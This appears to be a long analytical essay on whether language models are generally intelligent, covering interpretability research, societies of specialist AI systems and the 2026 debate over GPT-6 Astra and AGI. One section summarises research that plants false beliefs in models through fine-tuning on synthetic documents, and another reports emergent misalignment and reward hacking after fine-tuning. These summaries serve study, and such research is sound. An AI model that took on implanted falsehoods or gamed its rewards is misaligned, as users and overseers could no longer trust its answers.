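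Haiku also used a single arithmetic feature across several subjects, although the feature is a heuristic like those in section 8. It responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active when the model calculated 36 + 59, when it predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement, and when it worked out the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

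The model also uses some of the same features for different languages. The researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. They had to make the synonym features six times as active as they were in the English prompt, which is unnaturally strong. Across a wider range of texts, translations of the same text shared the most features in the middle layers, and they shared more in Haiku than in a smaller model.

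*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also found shared representations, and showed that altering a few features in a model's last layers could change its output language. But sharing concepts doesn't guarantee equal access to facts. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that a model can answer a multi-step question in English and fail the same question in another language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that even the character a chatbot plays has a somewhat different internal representation in each language.

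Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The examples show that Haiku can share concepts in this way, but not how often it does.

### Forty thousand documents about a false fact

A model may repeat a new fact without using it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) say that a model believes an implanted fact deeply if it uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents things it learned normally. They implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared prompting, editing the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the fact as true. Another language model wrote these documents, which included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers.

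One false fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The researchers asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on the documents generally used the false fact in these tasks, as did models given it in the prompt. Edited models did poorly at this. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law even changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

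The methods differed more when another model argued against the false fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave it up, but the models trained on documents mostly defended it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later used synthetic documents to train a model to accept facts listed in its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave up the beliefs after repeated objections.

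Implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The city model has only one law of gravity, so it could not do both. Slocum and colleagues could also train probes to tell most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, and the exceptions were plausible claims about recent events.

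The number of documents affects what we can conclude. Slocum and colleagues generated them from a detailed description of a world in which each fact was true, including some of its implications. They found that variety among the documents was one of the main reasons the beliefs spread. Some of the beliefs may therefore have spread because the training documents stated the implications directly, much as the switchboard's operator entered the bridge closure four times. The effect on estimates about distant planets is harder to explain this way, though the researchers don't rule it out.

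### How much of a workspace

In *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that language models contain something like the workspace of section 6, a small shared space through which specialised processes exchange messages. They use the Jacobian lens, which finds patterns in a network's activations that make the network more likely to output a particular word, either immediately or later.

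To build the lens, researchers measure how small changes to the activations at a middle layer, $h_\ell$, affect those at the last layer, $h_L$, and average the results over many prompts and positions in the text. If $u_w$ is the list of numbers the network uses to score the word $w$ at the end, the lens's pattern for that word is

$$j_w = J^{\top} u_w, \qquad J = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}$$

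If a small change raises the score for "bridge" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another, its average effect is 2, so the lens detects it. If the change instead lowers the score by 3 in the second context, the average is zero and the lens misses it.

Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the part of the activations that a few of these patterns can reproduce when added together. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places it in a band of middle layers. J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations. When the researchers asked Claude to concentrate on one subject while solving a problem about another, the lens detected the first subject.

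Interventions confirm that these patterns affect models' output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports adding the patterns for 300 words, one at a time, to the middle layers of 19 language models. In 18 of them, at least 92 per cent of the words became the model's top prediction out of 1,500 candidates. In the remaining model, the figure was 52 per cent at that depth and 98.7 per cent at a later layer.

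It is less clear that the patterns form a workspace. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what the lens favours. For a change in direction $v$, the strength of its response is

$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ is how steady the effect stays over later words, and $\rho_c$ is how consistent it is across contexts. The last two run from 0 to 1. A direction with an average effect of 4 but 0.5 for both steadiness and consistency gets a strength of 1, while one with an average effect of 2 and 0.9 for both gets 1.62.

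This explains why the lens detected what Claude was concentrating on, since that subject stays the same from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues also proved that the lens's directions can account for almost none or almost all of the variance, so the 10 per cent figure is consistent with a workspace of limited capacity but isn't strong evidence for one. They take no position on whether the lens has found a workspace.

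The term "workspace" is partly justified. A signal that has the same effect in many contexts is much like a message that many processes can read, and models can put these signals into words. But in global workspace theory, messages also compete for space, and specialist processes use the winning message in their own calculations. Averaging a signal's effects on the model's words can't show whether either of these happens. A better test would be to change "six weeks" to "two weeks" in J-space and check whether the advice about both the baker's van and the loan changed.

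### Coupling and reasoning from one model

Training in one subject can also change a model's behavior in others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws, and found that the models then behaved badly when asked general questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so the flaws alone can't explain it. *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) reported that implanting beliefs with synthetic documents did not prevent a similar effect from training on reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

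This phenomenon, called emergent misalignment, shows that the subjects are coupled inside the network, but not that the network reasons about them from one model. If the switchboard's owners told all four specialists to be rude, their answers on every subject would change, even though the specialists had shared no facts. A security flaw in a program implies nothing about how to answer an unrelated question, so training on insecure code may similarly shift a general tendency that affects all of a model's answers.

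If a language model uses a single model of the world across tasks, learning that a bridge has closed should lead to consistent changes in its answers about ambulance routes and bakery deliveries, but shouldn't change its answer about the pass mark for an exam. To test this, researchers could train a language model on a few documents that state one new fact and none of its consequences, then ask it questions about several subjects. If its answers reflect the consequences only after it has trained on thousands of documents that state them, it has probably learned them separately.

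Researchers could also look inside the network, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas. They could find the activations that represent the bridge as closed when the model answers a question about deliveries, change them, and make the same change when it answers questions about ambulances and loans. If one change corrects all three answers, the subjects share a representation of the bridge, but if each subject needs its own change, the model represents the bridge separately for each, as the switchboard does. The bridge's state would have to be stored in the weights, because even a model with separate stores of knowledge could read it from the prompt each time.

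## Whether a collection of specialists can be generally intelligent

If the experiments proposed at the end of section 9 showed that a language model represents the bridge separately for each subject, the model would resemble the switchboard. It could still be generally intelligent if enough specialists, properly organised, can do whatever a single connected model can. Several researchers think they can, though their designs differ in how they divide the work and combine the results.

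### Four ways to organise specialists

*The Society of Mind* (Minsky, 1986) describes the human mind as a collection of agents, small processes that each do something simple without thinking. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder switches on Begin, Add and End. Add switches on Find, Get and Put, which use other agents to see, grasp and move. Orders mostly pass down a tree, but some agents depend on each other. See may be unable to count the blocks until Move shifts the one in front, and Move needs See to keep the arm from hitting anything.

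Minsky wrote in *ONR Final Report 1988* that because these agents use different internal languages, they can't understand one another, and each must learn to exploit the others' effects without knowing how they are produced. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes the mechanisms Minsky proposed for this. A K-line switches on a set of agents that worked well together before. A paranome links different representations of the same thing, so that a change to one changes the others. With a paranome for the reopening date, the switchboard's contract specialist would have had the engineers' new estimate as soon as the delivery specialist did. Singh also notes that few people had tried to implement much of the theory.

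*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translation. Software represents every task and service as a point in a space where similar things are close together, and sends each task to the nearest services. If no suitable service is nearby, the task goes to a service that develops new ones. Drexler argued that a collection that can extend itself this way is already general AI. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the C in CAIS, which stands for "comprehensive", "does the work of the G in AGI". The services may also share knowledge. A translation service, for example, has a narrow task but can translate better if it knows a lot about the world.

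Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, expect that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this patchwork AGI. In their example, agent A, which has to produce a financial report, asks agent B to find market news and company filings, agent C to extract the revenue and income from the filings, and agent D to analyse the trends by running code. Agent A then writes the summary. They think such networks make economic sense, because using the most capable model for every task is needlessly expensive. A network may not need an agent like A, since agents could find each other and buy skills in a market.

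*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes societies of small models, each trained to be superhuman in one field with the help of an explicit map of its concepts. For example, a question about diabetic kidney disease goes to an orchestrator, which divides it among specialists in diabetes, kidneys, hearts, drugs and clinical guidelines. The order in which they work matters, because the drug specialist's answer depends on how well the kidneys are working. The specialists can consult each other, and a final stage compares their answers with one another and with the guidelines. Belova and colleagues include this stage because a loose collection of experts would leave conflicts unresolved.

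Their best evidence concerns single specialists. A medical model with 14 billion weights was trained on questions that required linking up to three facts, and it could answer questions that required four or five. On the hardest questions, it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are much larger but have since been replaced by newer models. They also cite gains of 1.8 to 8.2 per cent from routing questions to suitable models. These gains are useful, but they don't show that a society of specialists can handle a problem that nobody divided up in advance.

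### Many pieces of knowledge or one architecture

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog Overcoming Bias how AI would develop, and partly whether generality comes from accumulating pieces. In *I Heart Cyc* (2008), Hanson defended Cyc, a project whose staff were entering common-sense facts by hand as logical statements. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that content therefore mattered more than architecture, the overall design of the program. Hanson found this plausible. In 2010 he compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got a great many details right, and which no single brilliant theory could improve much.

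Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained hardly any real knowledge. He argued that if someone replaced all its English names with random strings, it might still count and do a little logic, whereas Deep Blue would play chess as well as before. Hanson replied that replacing every word a person spoke or heard would also ruin their ability to converse.

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, a later post in the debate, Yudkowsky doubted that specialised AIs would ever be able to do what a person can together, but not individually. A skill such as biological research depends on many mental processes that also serve other skills, so a machine with that skill could learn many other jobs. He compared a machine with only that skill to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. He also expected AIs with different architectures to have great difficulty sharing what they had learned.

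Cyc did not lead to general AI, and the retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* lists Cyc's prospects among the predictions that are relatively easy to score. Language models have partly vindicated both sides. One kind of network learned about law, medicine and programming without anyone building a part for each, which fits Yudkowsky's argument better than Hanson's, but it needed an enormous amount of text. Lenat was right that a general system would need a great deal of content, but wrong that people would have to enter it by hand first. Exchanging knowledge has also proved easier than Yudkowsky expected, because models from different companies can read each other's writing. However, knowledge stored in one network's weights still can't simply be copied into a network of a different design.

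Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, drew a related contrast in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). In a task-based approach, developers train a system for each task, much as engineers had to design a separate device for each use of electricity. In a generalisation-based approach, a system learns broad skills and can then do new tasks with little or no practice, as people can. Ngo expected the task-based approach to work where data are plentiful, but not for jobs like running a company, because nobody can give a machine thousands of careers' worth of practice.

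GPT-3, released the same year, was trained only to predict text, but it generalised to translation and answering questions. Since then, developers have added much more training on particular kinds of task, especially mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The strongest models' abilities therefore come partly from generalisation and partly from this specialised training, and we can't tell from their scores alone how much each contributes.

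The contrast may also be a matter of degree. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that a system has to start understanding patterns more abstractly to memorise more and more of them. If so, a network that starts as a collection of separate skills may become more unified as it learns.

### Too many links to prepare

Ten specialists form 45 pairs and $2^{10} - 11$, or 1,013, groups of two or more. Twenty form 190 pairs and over a million groups. If the builders have to prepare a link for every group whose knowledge might combine, the work soon becomes impractical as specialists are added.

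Minsky conjectured that common-sense knowledge falls into clumps that need few connections with each other, so a mind could grow without needing more links per part. He compared this with Claude Shannon's theorem that most logical functions of many variables require impossibly large circuits. Engineers rarely run into this problem because the functions they want are nearly always built from simpler ones. Minsky admitted that he had no formal theory of when few links are enough, and warned that too much insulation between parts makes a system incoherent. He is probably right about most questions, but the ambulance specialist does need the exam specialist on the Tuesday of the exam, so a system with few permanent links needs a way to make new ones.

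An orchestrator can do this by assembling a group of specialists when a question arrives. Nobody then has to prepare 1,013 links, but the orchestrator has to identify which specialists to call. Drexler's matching by similarity is not enough on its own. Suppose someone asks for the quickest route to the hospital at half past eight on Tuesday, and the software scores each specialist's closeness to the question from 0 to 1. The ambulance specialist might score 0.95 and the exam specialist 0.05. Those scores are reasonable given what the question is about, but the quickest route still depends on the exam. To call the exam specialist, the orchestrator would need some information about how exams affect traffic, which it was supposed to leave to the specialists.

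### Who settles a disagreement

Combining the specialists' answers raises a similar problem, because something has to choose between answers that conflict. A third specialist may have too little information about either subject to do this, and a fourth may have to settle its disagreements with the first two. If the system that chooses has a general model of the world, then the collection already includes a general reasoner.

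Even noticing a disagreement can take general knowledge. Wednesday's advice to hire a second van doesn't explicitly contradict the advice that the baker had nothing to report to the bank. The two conflict only because needing an extra van for six weeks suggests a disruption long enough that the baker must report it.

In *The Society of Mind*, a conflict between agents can end without a judge. If Builder would add a block while another agent, Wrecker, would knock the tower down, their deadlock weakens the agent above them, Play-with-Blocks. If the deadlock lasts, a rival of Play-with-Blocks, such as Sleep, takes control. This stops a mind from getting stuck, but the outcome depends on which agent is strongest, and that agent may be wrong. Minsky accepted that tiny agents know too little to negotiate and that only larger agencies could do so. On Singh's reading, a manager can also look for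 a third agent whose point of view makes the conflict disappear, though it would need some way to find the right one.

Managers in Minsky's theory work from summaries because the full details would overwhelm them, but a summary can omit the fact that matters. For example, the exam specialist might report that Tuesday's paper will go ahead with a late start for some candidates, and leave out the forty cars. Minsky also describes a B-brain, a part of the brain that supervises another part without understanding its work. It can recognise signs that the other part is confused or repeating itself, according to Nygren's *Glossary of Terms*, which collects definitions from the book. The ambulance specialist gave its wrong answer promptly and showed no such signs.

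The newer proposals avoid the regress by including a general component. The orchestrator that Belova and colleagues describe is a language model with broad training, and Tomašev and colleagues allow that their agents may all be copies of one base model. Many of today's agent teams consist of general language models with different instructions and tools, so their success is only weak evidence that narrow parts would be enough.

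A group of generally intelligent members can also fail to combine what they know. Suppose four advisers are choosing between two exam halls. All four know the same two advantages of the first hall, and each knows a different advantage of the second. Together they know four advantages of the second hall and two of the first, but if they discuss mainly what they all know, they will choose the first. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Consilience* (2026) cites an analysis of many such experiments, which found that human groups spent much more time discussing shared information than information only one member had, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups of language models make many of the same mistakes on HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks of this kind, and adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't reliably help.

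### Knowledge that no member holds

Markets are the best counterexample to the regress. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out that nobody has all the information needed to run an economy, yet people's plans fit together. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it. They don't have to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. The price gives them the part of other people's knowledge that affects their decisions, so no central reasoner has to understand the whole.

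Edwin Hutchins described a smaller case in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigators on a US Navy ship. Sailors on each side of the ship took bearings on landmarks, another sailor recorded them, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart. The ship was where the lines crossed, but the sailors taking the bearings did not need to know where that was. When the gyrocompass failed as the ship entered harbour, the team had to correct every bearing by hand. Over the next few dozen bearings they settled into an efficient way to share the arithmetic, which nobody had planned.

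So a group can solve a problem, and even reorganise itself, without any member having a model of the whole. The regress therefore fails as a proof. These groups give less support to the switchboard, though, because their members are people. Singh makes the same point about Minsky's comparison with a society, whose individuals are general-purpose, unlike Minsky's agents. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin double can redesign the can, and a sailor who notices a colleague falling behind can take over a sum. The navigators also had a chart of the harbour, and their results combined easily because they all went onto it.

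Markets and science are also bad at some things a general model should do well. A price is a single number, so it can rise when vans become scarce but can't convey that a bridge is now open to pedestrians. Nobody charges for using the street outside the school, so the baker can't learn about Tuesday's traffic jam from a price. Even if the city introduced a charge, officials would have to foresee the jam to set the right charge for that morning.

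Scientists can connect ideas from distant fields, but it may take decades. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers go cold and numb. Hardly anyone had cited the two groups of papers together, and nobody had published the suggestion that fish oil might help. A trial three years later found that it helped some patients. Scientists as a group already had the knowledge to suggest this treatment, but had not used it.

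### Repairing the switchboard

The switchboard's owners could copy several of these arrangements. For example, they could keep the four specialists and add a router that sends each question to the specialist whose subject it most resembles. The table shows which of the week's failures each repair would fix.

| Repair | Tuesday's jam | Wednesday's loan | Thursday's footway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send exam dates to the ambulance specialist | fixed | not fixed | not fixed |
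| Compare the specialists' answers before sending them | not fixed | fixed, if the checker knows how vans bear on the loan | not fixed |
| Keep one shared record of places, times and dates | fixed, if specialists check who else is on a street | fixed | not fixed |
| Let the system revise the shared record's categories, and retrain specialists to use them | fixed | fixed | fixed |

Comparing answers would not have prevented Tuesday's jam, because the router asked only the ambulance specialist for a route and had no other answer to compare. A shared record works better. Once the other specialists have entered their cars and vans, the ambulance specialist can search the record by street and time, as the city model does, and nobody has to build a link between exams and ambulances. All four specialists also read the same reopening date.

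The footway is harder, because the record lists bridges only as open or closed. Drexler would commission a new service, but the software looks for one only if no existing service is close to the task. A question about taking bread across the bridge is very close to the delivery specialist's task, even if that specialist can't represent a footway. The system would have to notice that the specialist's answer is bad, trace the fault to the category "open", and replace that category with a list of who can cross. It would then have to work out what the change means for candidates, patients and trolleys. A person could do this, and a good language model might too, but neither is a narrow specialist.

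After the last repair, the switchboard has a shared picture of the city and something that can revise it. It is now close to the city model, with four specialists attached to do calculations. Keeping the specialists may well be sensible, since a dedicated route planner is faster and uses less computation than a general reasoner. A collection of specialists can therefore be generally intelligent, but much of its generality will come from what the specialists share and from whatever reorganises them when their categories no longer fit the problem.

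### What is being assessed

A claim that "the system" is generally intelligent may refer to a single model, a model with tools, a team of agents or everything a company runs. Even a single model can be a collection. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router activates only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, at a time. Drexler reports that this can increase a network's capacity 100 to 1,000 times with little extra computation. Training shapes the router and experts together, so the experts don't have to correspond to subjects such as law or medicine.

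AGI Society lists a score of 57.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult expert questions, and marks it as a score with tools. It therefore measures Astra and the tools together, as the scores in section 4 measured Astra and a harness.

The choice matters most when people add up the achievements of separate systems, which AGI Society warned against in September 2026. Suppose one of a company's models can prove theorems but can't operate a web browser, and another can operate a browser but can't prove theorems. The company would get credit for both skills on a list of tasks. But neither model could find a conjecture on a website and prove it, and if the two aren't connected, a customer would have to pass the conjecture from one to the other. The customer would be doing the router's job and would have to count as part of the system.

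Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a connected network of agents would count as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved tasks that none of its agents could solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects. A network that hires people for narrow jobs could still count in a weaker sense, provided that the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work. As with the task counts in section 2, it remains an open question how wide the range must be.

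They also think the change could come suddenly, if someone introduced an orchestrator that divided up tasks better. No individual agent would have improved, so testing the agents one at a time would miss the change. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same gap in safety testing, where checking each agent doesn't establish that the whole network is safe. The reverse mistake is to credit a company with a general system because its separate products cover a long list of tasks. The company would first have to submit its products as one system, with a single place to send questions and no employee deciding which model gets each question.

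## The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In September 2026 the leaders of two companies linked the arrival of AGI to one model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't officially call Astra AGI.

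Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI with chips, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Nvidia does have a definition, which Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* gives as top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests across a range of fields. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A machine that passed every accountancy exam but couldn't keep a firm's books for a year might meet Nvidia's definition but not OpenAI's.

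虎嗅网 argues that the debate would have ended if a machine had crossed the threshold, so the continuing disagreement shows that none has. That would follow only if everyone had the same threshold in mind. Most people in this dispute agree about what Astra can do but disagree about what a machine must do to count as AGI.

### General since 2023

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. Musser recounts that they based this on the ability of language models of the time to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas now suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains a much broader ability. People can then ask the system for anything they can put into words.

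People can reason without language. Some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. They can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

A model that accepts any request may still answer badly. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning in the ten-domain test described in section 2. But Agüera y Arcas is describing range, which he treats as separate from quality, and models like GPT-4 did have an unusually wide range. Someone who thinks AGI must also reach a human level can accept all his facts and still say that it had not arrived.

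### The standard we apply to people

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, hold that AGI requires human-level ability, and they think language models have reached it. They argued this in a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, months before Astra. According to Johnson's account for the university, they first reject requirements that no person meets. A person can be generally intelligent without knowing everything, mastering every task or avoiding all mistakes, so they argue that a machine can too. They also don't require a machine to think the way people do.

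Chen and colleagues then consider three levels of evidence, like those we might use to judge a person. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. The next level is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an olympiad, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly anyone achieves. They hold that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

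This is the most careful argument for arrival, and it depends on drawing the same conclusion from the same evidence for people and machines. We can infer a lot from a person's olympiad medal because people who win one can nearly always follow a film, remember yesterday and notice that the rent is due. Melanie Mitchell's objection to human exams as benchmarks (section 1) applies here, since a machine's abilities may not go together in the same way. Chen and colleagues can reply that their case rests on many kinds of evidence rather than one exam, but they would still need evidence about the ordinary abilities that nobody thinks to test in a medallist.

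### Good answers and poor judgement

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a reply to the *Nature* comment. The paper argues that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that benchmarks provide little evidence of this. It compares language models to pigeons that psychologists trained in the 1960s to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons also succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people.

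They also cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently. This difference matters to anyone relying on the answers, but a score that counts only matching ratings would not show it.

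An example from 2026 supports the complaint about judgement. 虎嗅网 describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without checking whether it should, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. The loss alone is weak evidence, since new shops run by people also lose money. The late rent is stronger evidence, because the system presumably had the information it needed, and the problem would have been easy as an exam question.

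Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing about what the term "AGI" originally meant. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition, but that definition gives high scores to agents that specialize in simple tasks, as section 5 explains. Early definitions varied enough that both sides can find one that supports their position.

### Task lengths at 50 and 80 per cent

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models struggle with long tasks. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's results. In a simple form of the curve, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

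$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $k$ sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Task length and $h$ are both measured by how long a person takes to do the task, and the model may finish much sooner.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR's horizon for GPT-5 in 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures make $k$ about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours and 99 per cent of tasks that take about half a minute.

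Horizons then grew quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon at 50 per cent success of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and the model had completed most of the shorter ones. The horizons that 虎嗅网 gives for Astra (section 2) may be those of Opus 4.6, since the 50 per cent figure is the same. Whichever model they describe, raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent cuts the horizon by about nine tenths, from 12 hours to 70 minutes.

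Increasing task length by the same factor can also add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon lies in the 2-to-30-minute range, where difficulty changes so little that a small change in ability can move the horizon a long way.

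In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports rapid gains, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We would expect this if recent gains come largely from the training on checkable answers described in section 10.

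By the end of 2026, the objection about long tasks had weakened considerably for software, but the objection about judgement had not. Reliability still limits what models can do unsupervised. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the whole job correctly only about 11 per cent of the time, unless someone or something catches its errors. Chen and colleagues would say that we don't demand perfect reliability from people either, which is a fair reply to anyone who requires perfection, but an employer can reasonably expect a higher success rate than this.

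### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus has also specified what would count as strong evidence for generality. On 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a bet on ten tasks, which *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists in full. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

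Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks: follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write an accurate short biography, and learn almost any new video game within hours. Two more, writing legal briefs without inventing cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, require expertise. The other four are at the limits of human ability: writing Pulitzer-worthy books and Oscar-worthy screenplays, making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed.

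In a September 2026 post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He may have been too strict about two of them. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most human testers, although those games are much simpler than commercial ones. It also turned OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations into a form that a computer could check, but a later clarification of that task requires success on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so one proof isn't enough.

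Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. A system that did everything the list expects of ordinary adults and experts would have only six successes, so to reach eight it would need at least two from the group at the limits of human ability, and hardly any person could do that. But Marcus and Brundage said only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which doesn't make failure strong evidence against it. Forrester also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate to these tasks after helping to develop the ten-domain definition, but the bet came about ten months before the definition.

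### Creativity and efficient learning

Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The best evidence against such doubts about AI in general comes from mathematics. OpenAI has announced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which has had a million-dollar prize since 2000. But a stronger internal model produced the solution, so it doesn't refute what Goertzel said about Astra. Axios credits Astra with helping to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

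Before the Navier–Stokes proof, Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI solutions to some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because some of those problems had stayed open for lack of attention and the models had mostly recombined known techniques. Lack of attention can't explain why the Navier–Stokes problem stayed open, since it had eluded specialists for generations. The proof may have recombined known techniques, but if recombination can solve such a problem, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count as creative.

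Creativity also includes finding a question worth asking, and here the evidence favours Goertzel. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Nobody can check by computer whether an evaluation is worth running. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

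Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that today's models are too large and need too much training data. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. A person who takes in 20,000 words a day for twenty years encounters about 150 million words, while a model trained on ten trillion words has processed nearly 70,000 times as many. No result from 2026 answers this objection, because Astra succeeded at learning new games only after its enormous training.

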